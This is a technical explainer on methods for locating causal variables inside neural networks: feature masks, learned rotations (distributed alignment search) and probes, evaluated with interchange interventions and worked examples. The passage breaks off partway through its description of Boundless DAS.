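# Feature masks, learned rotations and probes for locating causal variables in neural networks

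## Causal variables, features and interchange interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A researcher with access to the network can read and change any of these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they mean. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to describe the computation as an algorithm that a person can follow, usually one with intermediate steps. For example, a network that adds 17 and 25 may compute that the ones digits produce a carry, and a network that answers multiple-choice questions may first determine which position holds the right answer and then retrieve its letter. Researchers who suspect that a network computes such an intermediate quantity need to find out whether it does and, if so, which part of the network's internal state holds it.

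Researchers use three main methods to locate a causal variable in a neural network's internal state. They select features from a ready-made set with a mask, learn new coordinates for the internal state by gradient descent, or fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable's value from the internal state. Comparing these methods requires stating the hypothesis exactly and using a test that applies to all three.

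### The high-level causal model

The hypothesis about what the network computes is written as a *high-level causal model*, which is a small, human-readable algorithm with named variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. An intermediate quantity in the high-level causal model, such as the carry, is a *causal variable*.

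*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two-digit addition as an example. Let $x_{10}$ and $x_1$ be the tens and ones digits of the first number, and $y_{10}$ and $y_1$ those of the second. The carry $C$ is 1 if $x_1 + y_1$ exceeds 9, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the remainder when $x_1 + y_1$ is divided by 10, and the digits before it are $x_{10} + y_{10} + C$. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1, the last digit is 2, and the answer is 42.

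An intervention on this model overrides one mechanism and holds its variable at a chosen value. In an *interchange intervention*, the model runs on a *base input*, here 17 + 25, and the chosen value is the one the variable takes on a *source input*, here 30 + 47. The ones digits of the source add up to 7, so its carry is 0. Changing the carry in the base run from 1 to 0 makes the leading digit 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and leaves the last digit at 2, so the model outputs 32 instead of 42. An output of 32 is useful to look for in the network because it is not the correct answer to either input (the source's is 77).

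### The same intervention inside the network

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called a *hidden vector*. The vector's *site* is its layer and token position. Each coordinate of a hidden vector in its original form is a *neuron*. The carry may have its own neuron, or it may be spread over many neurons that each also help represent other things.

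For this reason the framework allows a change of coordinates. A *featurizer* $F$ is a function that maps a hidden vector to new coordinates, ideally with an inverse $F^{-1}$ that recovers the vector exactly. These coordinates are the *features*. If $F$ leaves the vector unchanged, the features are the neurons. If $F$ multiplies the vector by an orthogonal matrix, it rotates the axes, and each feature is the hidden vector's component along one of the new axes.

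To intervene on the network, a researcher first runs it on the source input and records the hidden vector $h_s$ at the chosen site. The researcher then runs the base input up to the same site, which gives $h_b$, and replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = F^{-1}\big(m \odot F(h_s) + (1-m) \odot F(h_b)\big).$$

Here $m$ is a list with a 1 for each feature to swap and a 0 for each feature to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. The base run continues from $h'$ to its output.

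In the addition example, the intervention succeeds if the network answers 32. The swapped features must carry the information that there is no carry, and the later layers must use it. The swap must also preserve the base input's tens digits and the last digit of its answer. A wrong answer can hint at what went wrong. An output of 42 suggests that the swapped features did not affect the carry. An output of 37 would fit a swap that transferred the last digit of the source's answer along with its carry, and 72 would fit one that transferred the source's tens digits along with its carry. An output of 77 means that the swap transferred the source's whole answer.

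One success proves little, so researchers count successes over many pairs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level causal model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\}.$$

$D$ is the set of base and source pairs. $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ with the selected features $\Pi$ set to their values on source $s$, and $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level causal model's output on $b$ with the causal variable $X$ set to its value on $s$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair in which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly, so a low score reflects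 a bad hypothesis or a bad choice of features rather than the network's inability to add.

IIA equals task accuracy when base and source are the same input, but it is a much stricter test when they differ. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the measure, includes a small network that gives the right answer for all four combinations of two truth values but has an IIA of 81.25%. The network departs from the high-level causal model on six of 32 interventions, which cover two causal variables and sixteen ordered pairs of inputs.

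An intermediate IIA does not identify the inputs on which a hypothesis fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". At one site before the end of the input, they found features that appeared to hold the formula's final value, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them worked. The group with reliable swaps consisted mostly of inputs for which "A and B" was false. For those inputs, the final value equals C, so features that track only C appear to track the final value.

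### Which pairs to test

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the term "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, a study of the language model BERT. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The causal variable recorded which of the two words was more general. Copying a hidden vector from a source example should reverse BERT's answer if the source has the opposite value of this variable, and otherwise leave the answer unchanged. They ran about 7 million swaps at one site, one for every pair of examples in their dataset, and found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, within which the swaps had the predicted effect.

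A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) made this into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They proposed a high-level causal model and the hidden vectors that correspond to its variables, then checked the match with interchange interventions. They called a pair of examples "impactful" if the intervention should change the output, and counted a group of examples only if it contained at least one such pair.

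A selection with no features shows why that rule is needed. Swapping no features leaves the output unchanged, so the empty selection is right on every pair where the output should stay the same. In random addition problems the two carries agree about half the time, so the empty selection would score about 50%.

Pairs where the output should change have the opposite weakness. The *full-vector baseline*, which swaps the whole hidden vector without selecting features, can pass tests on these pairs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that the network reproduces the source run's output exactly when the swapped state is a complete cut, meaning that all influence of the input on the output passes through it. The last token's hidden vector at the final layer is a complete cut for next-token prediction, so a full-vector swap there will pass any test in which the expected output equals the source's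 answer.

Such coincidences are common in pairs that researchers design to isolate one variable. In one *MIB* pair, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 changes the high-level causal model's prediction from 92 to 82, which is also the source's answer. A swap that moves the source's entire answer therefore passes the test, even if no part of the hidden vector represents the carry separately. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the same swap produces 77 instead of the predicted 32, so it fails.

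Mueller and colleagues ran into this danger when they tested Llama-3.1 8B on pairs that always changed the carry. Both the full-vector baseline and a learned rotation seemed to locate the carry at the last token in the middle layers. They think the swaps were probably moving the tens digit of the answer, which in those pairs changes exactly when the carry does. The apparent success disappeared on randomly drawn pairs.

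Well-chosen pairs of inputs can also separate two causal variables. Suppose the base is a multiple-choice question that offers gray, black, white and pink under the letters A, B, C and D, and pink is correct. The source asks the same question with the letters E, Z, F and L and moves pink to third place, so its answer is F. If the selected features hold the *position* of the right answer, the swap should make the network answer C, the third letter in the base question, whereas if they hold the *letter*, it should answer F. If the source changed only the letters, the position would be the same in both inputs, so the swap could not test for it.

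Facts about cities show especially clearly why both kinds of pair are needed. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for one type of featurizer, the aim is to use a value from Tokyo to make a language model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language of Paris. In Mueller and colleagues' city questions, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under intervention, and half ask about another attribute, which should not change. Swapping everything the network represents about the city can succeed on the first half, but on the second half it brings in Japanese along with Japan, unless the two cities share the attribute being asked about.

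### Coordinates and selection

Neurons are one ready-made set of features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies another. It is a separate network that researchers train, without task labels, to rewrite hidden vectors as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a hidden vector $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and its decoder turns that list into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

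$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ gives the direction of one *dictionary feature* in the hidden vector space. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2$ plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$ on the total size of the feature values, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that the reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so an SAE is only approximately invertible. Mueller and colleagues therefore add the base input's reconstruction error, $h_b - \hat{h}_b$, back after decoding. Without that correction, the base run would change even if no features were swapped.

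Any search at a site thus requires choosing the coordinates in which to express the hidden vector and choosing which of those coordinates to swap. The methods differ mainly in which of these choices they learn, and from what evidence.

A mask selects from a set of coordinates that are fixed before the causal variable is considered. These may be neurons, dictionary features or principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the hidden vectors vary along them. *Differential binary masking* (DBM) learns the selection by training a mask with gradient descent until each feature is either swapped or left alone. The choice of coordinates limits what a mask can isolate. For example, if every neuron that responds to the carry also responds to the last digit of the answer, no selection of neurons can change the carry without also affecting the last digit.

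*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a rotation of the hidden vector. The researcher decides in advance to swap the first $k$ rotated coordinates, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until swapping them acts like changing the causal variable. DAS needs no separate selection step because it learns the coordinates for the hypothesized variable. Both DBM and DAS learn from interventions, using the outputs of the high-level causal model as their training target.

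To train a probe, the researcher records hidden vectors for many inputs, labels each with the value of the causal variable, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the vector. If the classifier is linear, its weights define one or more directions in the hidden vector space. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show how to complete those directions into a full rotation, so that interchange interventions can test them in the same way as a subspace found by DAS. But fitting the probe involves no intervention, so a probe can predict the label from information that the later layers never use.

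Geiger, Lu and colleagues found that probes and interchange interventions can give very different results in a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The causal variable was the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences, for instance whether one was more general than the other. Probes could predict this relation at nearly every site examined, and correcting for the probes' capacity to memorise did not change this result, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few of those sites.

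## Selecting features with a mask

A researcher searching for the carry at one site can either swap or keep each feature there, so $n$ features give $2^n$ possible selections. A hidden vector in GPT-2 small has 768 neurons, which allows about $10^{231}$ selections, and scoring each one requires running the network on every test pair.

Testing the features one at a time takes only $n$ rounds, but it can miss features that matter. Suppose two neurons both hold the carry and the later layers need only one of them. Swapping either neuron alone leaves the output at 42, so each looks irrelevant. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, raise this objection to methods that remove one input word at a time to see which words matter.

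Differential binary masking (DBM) gives each feature a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no choice, so gradient descent can adjust the numbers for all features together.

### Training the mask

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, mix the feature values of the two inputs as follows:

$$f = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\odot f_{\mathrm{base}} + \sigma(m/T)\odot f_{\mathrm{source}}.$$

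Here $m$ holds one trainable number per feature, positive or negative, instead of a 1 or 0. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns that number into a fraction. The feature keeps its base value when the fraction is 0, takes its source value when the fraction is 1, and takes a blend of the two in between. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the fraction rises from 0 to 1 as $m$ increases.

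The base run continues from the mixed features to its output. The training loss compares that output with $y$, the output that the high-level causal model predicts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{f}(b),\, y\big), \qquad y = \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow s}(b).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, $y$ is 32, so the loss falls as the probability of 32 rises. Gradient descent changes only $m$, while the network's weights and the featurizer stay fixed.

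Training gradually lowers the temperature $T$, which Mueller and colleagues take from 1.0 to 0.01. A feature with $m = 0.5$ has a fraction of 0.62 at a temperature of 1, 0.993 at 0.1, and almost exactly 1 at 0.01. At the same temperatures, a feature with $m = -0.5$ has fractions of 0.38, 0.007, and almost exactly 0. By the end of training, the mask is almost exactly 0 or 1 for every feature whose $m$ is not very close to zero. Once a feature's $m$ is far from zero compared with $T$, small changes in $m$ barely affect its fraction, so gradient descent can hardly reverse the choice. A higher temperature early in training lets gradient descent reverse more of these choices.

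Many versions add a penalty on the total size of the mask, scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$. Without this penalty, training doesn't push the mask value of a feature that has no effect on the output in either direction, so the feature may be selected by accident. Chaudhary and Geiger train on the cross-entropy alone. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, their mask for a city's country swaps 89% of the neurons, and their mask for its continent swaps 12%. Neurons that matter to neither attribute can be included in a mask or left out, so the 89% doesn't measure how many neurons hold the country.

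A strong penalty, however, may make the mask leave out features that the network uses, as long as the remaining ones are enough to change the output. De Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that judges whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest input that preserves the answer keeps a single 8, although the network must have counted all the 8s and 1s to be right so reliably.

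### From a soft mask to a hard one

A soft mask can pass a test that its rounded version fails. Suppose four features each have the value 1 on the base input and 0 on the source input, and the later layers treat the carry as absent when the features sum to less than 2.5. A mask with a fraction of 0.4 on each feature lowers the sum from 4 to 2.4, and the network answers 32 as predicted. Rounding turns all four fractions into 0, which returns the sum to 4 and the answer to 42. Rounding up can also cause a failure, because moving a feature 60% of the way to its source value may leave the last digit of the answer intact while a full swap changes it.

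Lowering the temperature is meant to close this gap before training ends. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) train the mask weights directly, without a temperature. They clamp the weights to the range from 0 to 1 and round them afterwards. They report that rounding typically has little effect, which they attribute to their sparsity penalty. De Cao and colleagues instead draw the weights at random during training, from a distribution that often gives exactly 0, so parts of the network's input are regularly removed in full. They treat any weight above 0 as a leak, because a scaled-down value still carries information.

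None of these techniques guarantees that rounding a particular mask is harmless. The evidence for a claim about a causal variable is therefore the rounded mask's IIA on pairs not used in training.

### Where the method and its names come from

De Cao and colleagues (2020) used masks for a different purpose, to find the input words that a prediction depends on. A variant of their method, DiffMask, does the same for whole hidden vectors. DiffMask uses no source input and no causal variable. It replaces masked words with a learned vector and is trained to mask as many words as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

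They also compared gradient descent with exhaustive search on a sentiment classifier small enough for exact search. DiffMask's selections agreed fairly well with the exact ones, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81, against 74 for a reinforcement-learning alternative. But DiffMask found an optimal selection for only 33% of the sentences, against 9% for the alternative. A trained mask therefore approximates the best subset well but is not guaranteed to find it.

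*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) moved the mask to individual neurons. The task was to make a verb agree in number with its subject. Over 25 runs, the method averaged 92.3% accuracy with 4.3 neurons, while a reinforcement-learning search with the same setting averaged 87.6% with 6.0 neurons and took about seven times as long. Chaudhary and Geiger also count a 2021 paper by Csordás and colleagues, who trained masks over a network's weights, among the precursors of DBM.

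Davies and colleagues added the source input and the predicted output. They studied how LLaMA-13B, a 40-layer language model, retrieves the value of a variable such as $x$ when it completes a short arithmetic problem. Their mask covers 1,640 components: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They specify what the right components should do with "desiderata", each a set of base inputs, source inputs and target outputs. The swap should produce the source's answer if the source gives $x$ a different value, but should leave the answer unchanged if the source changes only the operation, such as from addition to subtraction.

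Training on both desiderata selected nine attention heads and one MLP block. On held-out problems, swapping them gave the target output in 84% of the cases where the answer should change and 82% of those where it should stay the same. Training on the first desideratum alone selected ten late MLP blocks, for which the figures were 93% and 11%. The researchers suggest that these blocks write the final result of the calculation, so swapping them brings in the source's whole answer. The ten components from the full training also worked on multiplication (84% and 91%), which was not in the training data.

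Names and notation for these methods vary. DBM stands for "differential binary masking" in Chaudhary and Geiger's paper. Mueller and colleagues use the abbreviation for a single procedure that they call "desiderata-based masking" in their main text and "differential binary masking" in their appendix. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "desiderata-based component masking", although its mask selects directions in a hidden vector rather than components such as attention heads. The meaning of a mask weight also varies. In Davies and colleagues' notation, a weight of 0 means that the component takes its source value.

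| Work | What the mask selects | Replacement value | How weights reach 0 or 1 | Pressure towards a small selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues | Input words or hidden vectors | Learned filler vector | Random draws that include exact 0s | Minimises the number of words or vectors kept |
| Davies and colleagues | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Value on the source input | Clamping, then rounding | Penalty on the selection |
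| Chaudhary and Geiger | Neurons, dictionary features, learned directions | Value on the source input | Falling temperature | None |
| Mueller and colleagues | Neurons, principal components, dictionary features | Value on the source input | Falling temperature | None |
| Prakash and colleagues | Singular vectors | Value on the source input | Clamping, then rounding | Penalty on the selection |

### Neurons

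The simplest option is to apply the mask directly to the neurons. This requires no featurizer, and the swap loses no information. The usual objection is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this objection depends on which neurons researchers look at. An MLP block expands a hidden vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and then projects the list back down. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the block's output, whereas Arora and colleagues use the longer list inside the block. They expect its coordinates to be more meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating the list would change what the block computes.

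They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by keeping one set of neurons and fixing all others at their average values. For the same performance, sets of neurons from inside the MLP blocks could be about 100 times smaller than sets from the blocks' outputs. With a better way of scoring neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, which matched the sparsity of SAE features.

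This result supports using neurons as features, but it does not test DBM, because Arora and colleagues do not train a mask. They select the neurons that rank highest on a gradient-based estimate of importance. Their main test also concerns a whole behaviour, and a set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour need not isolate one intermediate quantity. A second experiment comes closer to isolating one. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to identify Texas and then Austin. The researchers found small groups of neurons for these steps, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

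### Principal components and singular vectors

Singular vectors are perpendicular directions like principal components, but researchers compute them without first subtracting the average hidden vector. Swapping along either kind of direction is exact, as with neurons, but the directions depend on which inputs the researcher uses to collect hidden vectors. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples were too few to give good principal components for one of their multiple-choice tasks.

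Prakash and colleagues use a mask over singular vectors to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The network must then answer what one of them believes a container holds. In the proposed high-level causal model, the network first determines the *position* of the correct drink (first or second in the story), then uses the position to look up the drink.

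To find the features that hold each variable, the researchers record 500 hidden vectors at a site and calculate their singular vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. Multiplying each column by its mask weight gives $V_m$, and the swap is

$$h' = W h_s + (I - W)\,h_b, \qquad W = V_m V_m^{\top}.$$

When the mask weights are 0 or 1, $W$ selects the part of a hidden vector along the selected directions, and the swap replaces only that part. The loss is $\lambda$ times the sum of the mask weights, minus the network's score (logit) for the predicted output.

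Rounding matters a good deal in this setup. The weight enters $W$ twice, so a weight of 0.6 swaps only 36% of a direction during training but all of it after rounding. Training also makes only 20 updates (one pass over 80 pairs in batches of four), so with a learning rate of 0.01 the optimiser can typically move a weight by only about 0.2 in total. Prakash and colleagues use the rounded mask for evaluation, so no direction is partially swapped when they measure accuracy.

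In one test, the base story's answer is coffee. The source story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, and its answer is tea. If the swapped features hold the drink, the network should output tea. If they hold the position, it should output beer, which is not the answer to either story but is in the same position in the base story as tea is in the source story. Swaps at the final token produced beer between layers 34 and 52 and tea after layer 56, which fits the proposed order of the two steps, position first and then drink.

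The unexpected answer "beer" is strong evidence that the network uses a position at this site. It is weaker evidence about the mask, because swapping the whole hidden vector gave the same answers in the same layers, so a mask that selected every direction would also have passed. The mask does show that part of the vector is enough. The researchers repeated the whole-vector tests on two other models, with similar results, but did not run the subspace tests on them because of the computation required.

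### Dictionary features

A mask over SAE features has many more entries than a mask over neurons, and most of them make no difference on a given input. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues use for Llama 3.1 8B have eight times as many features as the hidden vector has dimensions. In the best SAE that Chaudhary and Geiger tested at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, about 98% of the features were inactive, and the mask for a city's country swapped 1.5% of the features. Swapping a feature that is inactive in both the base and source runs has no effect, so each pair of inputs trains the mask only on the features that are active in at least one of the runs.

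Researchers have two ways to handle the information that the SAE's reconstruction loses. The first is to decode the mixed features and write the result back into the network. A low score can then mean either that the mask selected the wrong features or that the reconstruction destroyed information the task needs. Chaudhary and Geiger found that the damage from reconstruction ranged from slight to nearly total.

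The second way is Mueller and colleagues' correction, which adds back the base input's reconstruction error. For a hard mask $w$ of 0s and 1s, this simplifies to

$$h' = h_b + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(w \odot (f_{\mathrm{source}} - f_{\mathrm{base}})\big).$$

The SAE's reconstruction error always comes from the base input, so no mask can swap the information it contains. Suppose a direction has the value 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there is none, and the SAE reconstructs the 1 as 0.7. If we write back only the reconstruction, the value drops to 0.7 before any swap, and swapping in features from an input without a carry brings it to 0. If we also add back the error, the value is 1 before the swap but 0.3 afterwards, so the network may still add the carry.

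The first way therefore tests whether the SAE can replace the hidden vector, and the second tests whether its features hold enough of the causal variable to change that variable. Arora and colleagues prefer neurons partly because nobody can interpret the SAE's reconstruction error.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single dictionary with many local ones. It divides the space of hidden vectors into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions of variation around it, and fits them to 100 million hidden vectors without task labels. In *MIB*, the resulting features did better than a mask over neurons on five of eight localization tasks, and often came close to DAS.

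### What a fixed set of features offers

The main argument for applying a hard mask to ready-made features is that the features exist before the hypothesis does, so training can choose among them but cannot build a new direction that happens to produce the predicted outputs. This limits the ways a mask can succeed by accident. Accidental success is still possible because there are $2^n$ possible selections, and training uses the same predicted outputs that define success.

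Researchers can also reuse the features. Mueller and colleagues used SAEs from public collections, and the same dictionary works for a city's country, continent and language, so anyone can check whether two masks select the same features. Principal components and singular vectors are harder to reuse. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same position-then-drink mechanism at similar layers in a second set of stories, but the directions that encoded position were quite different.

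A soft mask might take 37% of one feature and 12% of another, whereas a hard mask gives a list of features that researchers can study separately. Arora and colleagues, for example, singled out one neuron whose existing, automatically generated description mentions state capitals. Rescaling this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

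However, the selected neurons may vary between runs. In the 25 runs of *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, three neurons appeared every time, while three others appeared in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs. An earlier study had already linked one of these less frequent neurons to grammatical number, so a neuron's absence from a single mask is weak evidence that it plays no part.

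A mask also cannot separate variables that are mixed within a single feature. A low score could therefore mean either that the carry is missing from the site or that it is spread across features that mix it with other variables.

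## Learning a rotated subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can separate variables that are mixed within single neurons, because it learns the $k$ directions to swap instead of choosing among existing features.

### One training step

Suppose the hidden vector has $d$ coordinates. The $k$ directions form the columns of a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows. The columns are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ as the hidden vectors of the base and the source, the intervention is

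$$h' = h_b + WW^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ gives the difference between the two vectors along each of the $k$ directions. Multiplying by $W$ turns those $k$ numbers into a change in the hidden vector. The part of $h_b$ perpendicular to all $k$ directions stays the same.

Rotating the vectors, swapping $k$ coordinates and rotating back gives the same result. For the addition example, a training step looks like this:

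1. Record $h_s$ on the source, 30 + 47, and $h_b$ on the base, 17 + 25.
2. Rotate both vectors so that the $k$ directions become the first $k$ axes, copy those $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
3. Finish the base run from $h'$ and compute the cross-entropy loss for the predicted answer, 32.
4. Change $W$ slightly to reduce the loss, and leave the network's weights as they are.

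Each update averages the loss over a batch of pairs. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues keep the matrix orthonormal throughout training, so it can rotate the hidden vector but not stretch it. If one direction doubled in length, $WW^{\top}$ would add four times the difference between source and base along it, and the network would receive a value that neither input produces.

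*ReFT* (2024) fine-tunes language models with almost the same formula as DAS, but without a source input. Training chooses both the directions and the values to write along them. DAS has less freedom, because it learns only the directions and must take the values from a run on the source input. ReFT outperformed other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods on commonsense reasoning.

DAS identifies a subspace rather than individual features. Rotating the $k$ learned axes within that subspace leaves $WW^{\top}$ unchanged, so the axes have no individual meaning.

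### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a network stores two variables, $x$ and $y$, in two neurons as $h = (x+y,\; x-y)$. The base has $x=0$ and $y=1$, so $h_b = (1,-1)$. The source has $x=1$ and $y=0$, so $h_s = (1,1)$. Changing only $x$ in the base should give $x=1$ and $y=1$, so the hidden vector should become $(2,0)$.

| What is swapped | Resulting vector | Values it represents |
|---|---|---|
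| First neuron | $(1,-1)$ | $x=0,\ y=1$ (no change) |
| Second neuron | $(1,1)$ | $x=1,\ y=0$ (both changed) |
| Both neurons | $(1,1)$ | $x=1,\ y=0$ (both changed) |
| Direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(2,0)$ | $x=1,\ y=1$ (only $x$ changed) |

No selection of neurons gives the right answer. The first neuron has the same value in both runs, so swapping it does nothing, and swapping the second brings in the source's $y$ together with its $x$.

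For the last row, let $w = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference $h_s - h_b = (0,2)$ has component $\sqrt{2}$ along $w$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,w = (1,1)$ to $h_b$ gives $(2,0)$. The swap works for every other pair too, because the component of $h$ is always $\sqrt{2}\,x$ along $w$ and $\sqrt{2}\,y$ along the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues use a similar network that also produces an output. It computes "p and q" by rotating its two inputs by 20° to get the values of two neurons, then outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 when $p=0$ and $q=1$, and 0.60 and 1.28 when both inputs are 1. Copying $p$ from the second case into the first should change the output to "true", but copying the first neuron's value gives a sum of 1.54, which is below the threshold. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives 1.88,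 so the output changes as predicted.

A mask can also solve the two-neuron example if its dictionary contains the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The hidden vector equals $x\,(1,1) + y\,(1,-1)$, so these directions give one feature for $x$ and one for $y$. A mask that swaps the first feature and keeps the second gives $1\cdot(1,1) + 1\cdot(1,-1) = (2,0)$, the same result as the learned direction. The choice between a mask and a rotation therefore depends on whether an existing dictionary contains the right directions.

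A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not learn a dictionary that works. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1, and all dictionary directions have length 1. When both variables are 1, the SAE can reconstruct $(2,0)$ from the features for $x$ and $y$, whose values add up to 2.83, or from one extra feature in the direction $(1,0)$ with a value of 2. The sparsity penalty is lower with the extra feature. If the base has $x=y=1$ and the source has $x=y=0$, changing $x$ alone should give $(1,-1)$, but swapping the extra feature gives $(0,0)$, and keeping it leaves $(2,0)$.

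### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on a small three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The network solved the task perfectly. The proposed high-level causal model has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair does. DAS can align both variables at once by giving each its own block of rotated coordinates and, where needed, its own source input.

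In the first layer, which had 16 neurons, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 1.00 with eight rotated coordinates per variable, 0.97 with two, and 0.88 with one. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and replacing each learned axis with its closest neuron gave 0.73. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. The rotation therefore matters, but neither comparison used a trained mask, which might have found a better set of neurons.

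A subspace that passes the test for "the left pair matches" might instead hold the two objects, which a later layer compares. To check this, the researchers froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace to isolate the identity of the first object. IIA was about 0.51, roughly chance, so they concluded that the network represents the equality relation itself.

They then ran the same test on a fine-tuned BERT, using the task from the 2020 study by Geiger, Richardson and Potts, in which the two sentences differ in one word. Being in a taxi entails being in a car, but negation reverses the direction of entailment, so not playing sitars does not entail not playing instruments. The high-level causal model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car".

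At layer 9, DAS found both variables with an IIA of 1.00, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each. For the entailment variable alone, 64 dimensions were enough. The nearest neurons gave an IIA of about 0.5. But this time a second rotation inside the entailment subspace isolated the identity of one of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Geiger, Wu and colleagues concluded that the subspace held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

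Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a subspace that holds the words passes every test for the relation. A perfect IIA therefore shows that the subspace contains enough information to determine the causal variable and that later layers use that information, but not that the network has already computed the variable at that site. A larger subspace has more room for the inputs from which a later layer could compute the variable.

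The second rotation also shows that gradient descent may miss the best subspace. When DAS searched the whole hidden vector for the word's identity, IIA at layer 9 was 0.93 to 0.96, lower than when it searched only the entailment subspace, even at the same subspace size. The wider search included every direction in that subspace. The researchers note that the starting point of training matters, so they ran each search three times.

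### Learning the size of the subspace

In DAS, the researcher chooses the subspace size $k$. The subspace may miss part of the variable if $k$ is too small, or include other information if it is too large. For a hidden vector with 1,024 coordinates, trying every size would take 1,024 training runs at each site, so researchers usually try a few. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), for example, compares sizes of 16, 22 and 32 in a study of addition and subtraction.

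Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. After the rotation, each causal variable occupies a block of neighbouring coordinates between a lower boundary $a$ and an upper boundary $b$. Coordinate $i$ gets the mask weight

$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-a}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-i}{\beta}\right),$$

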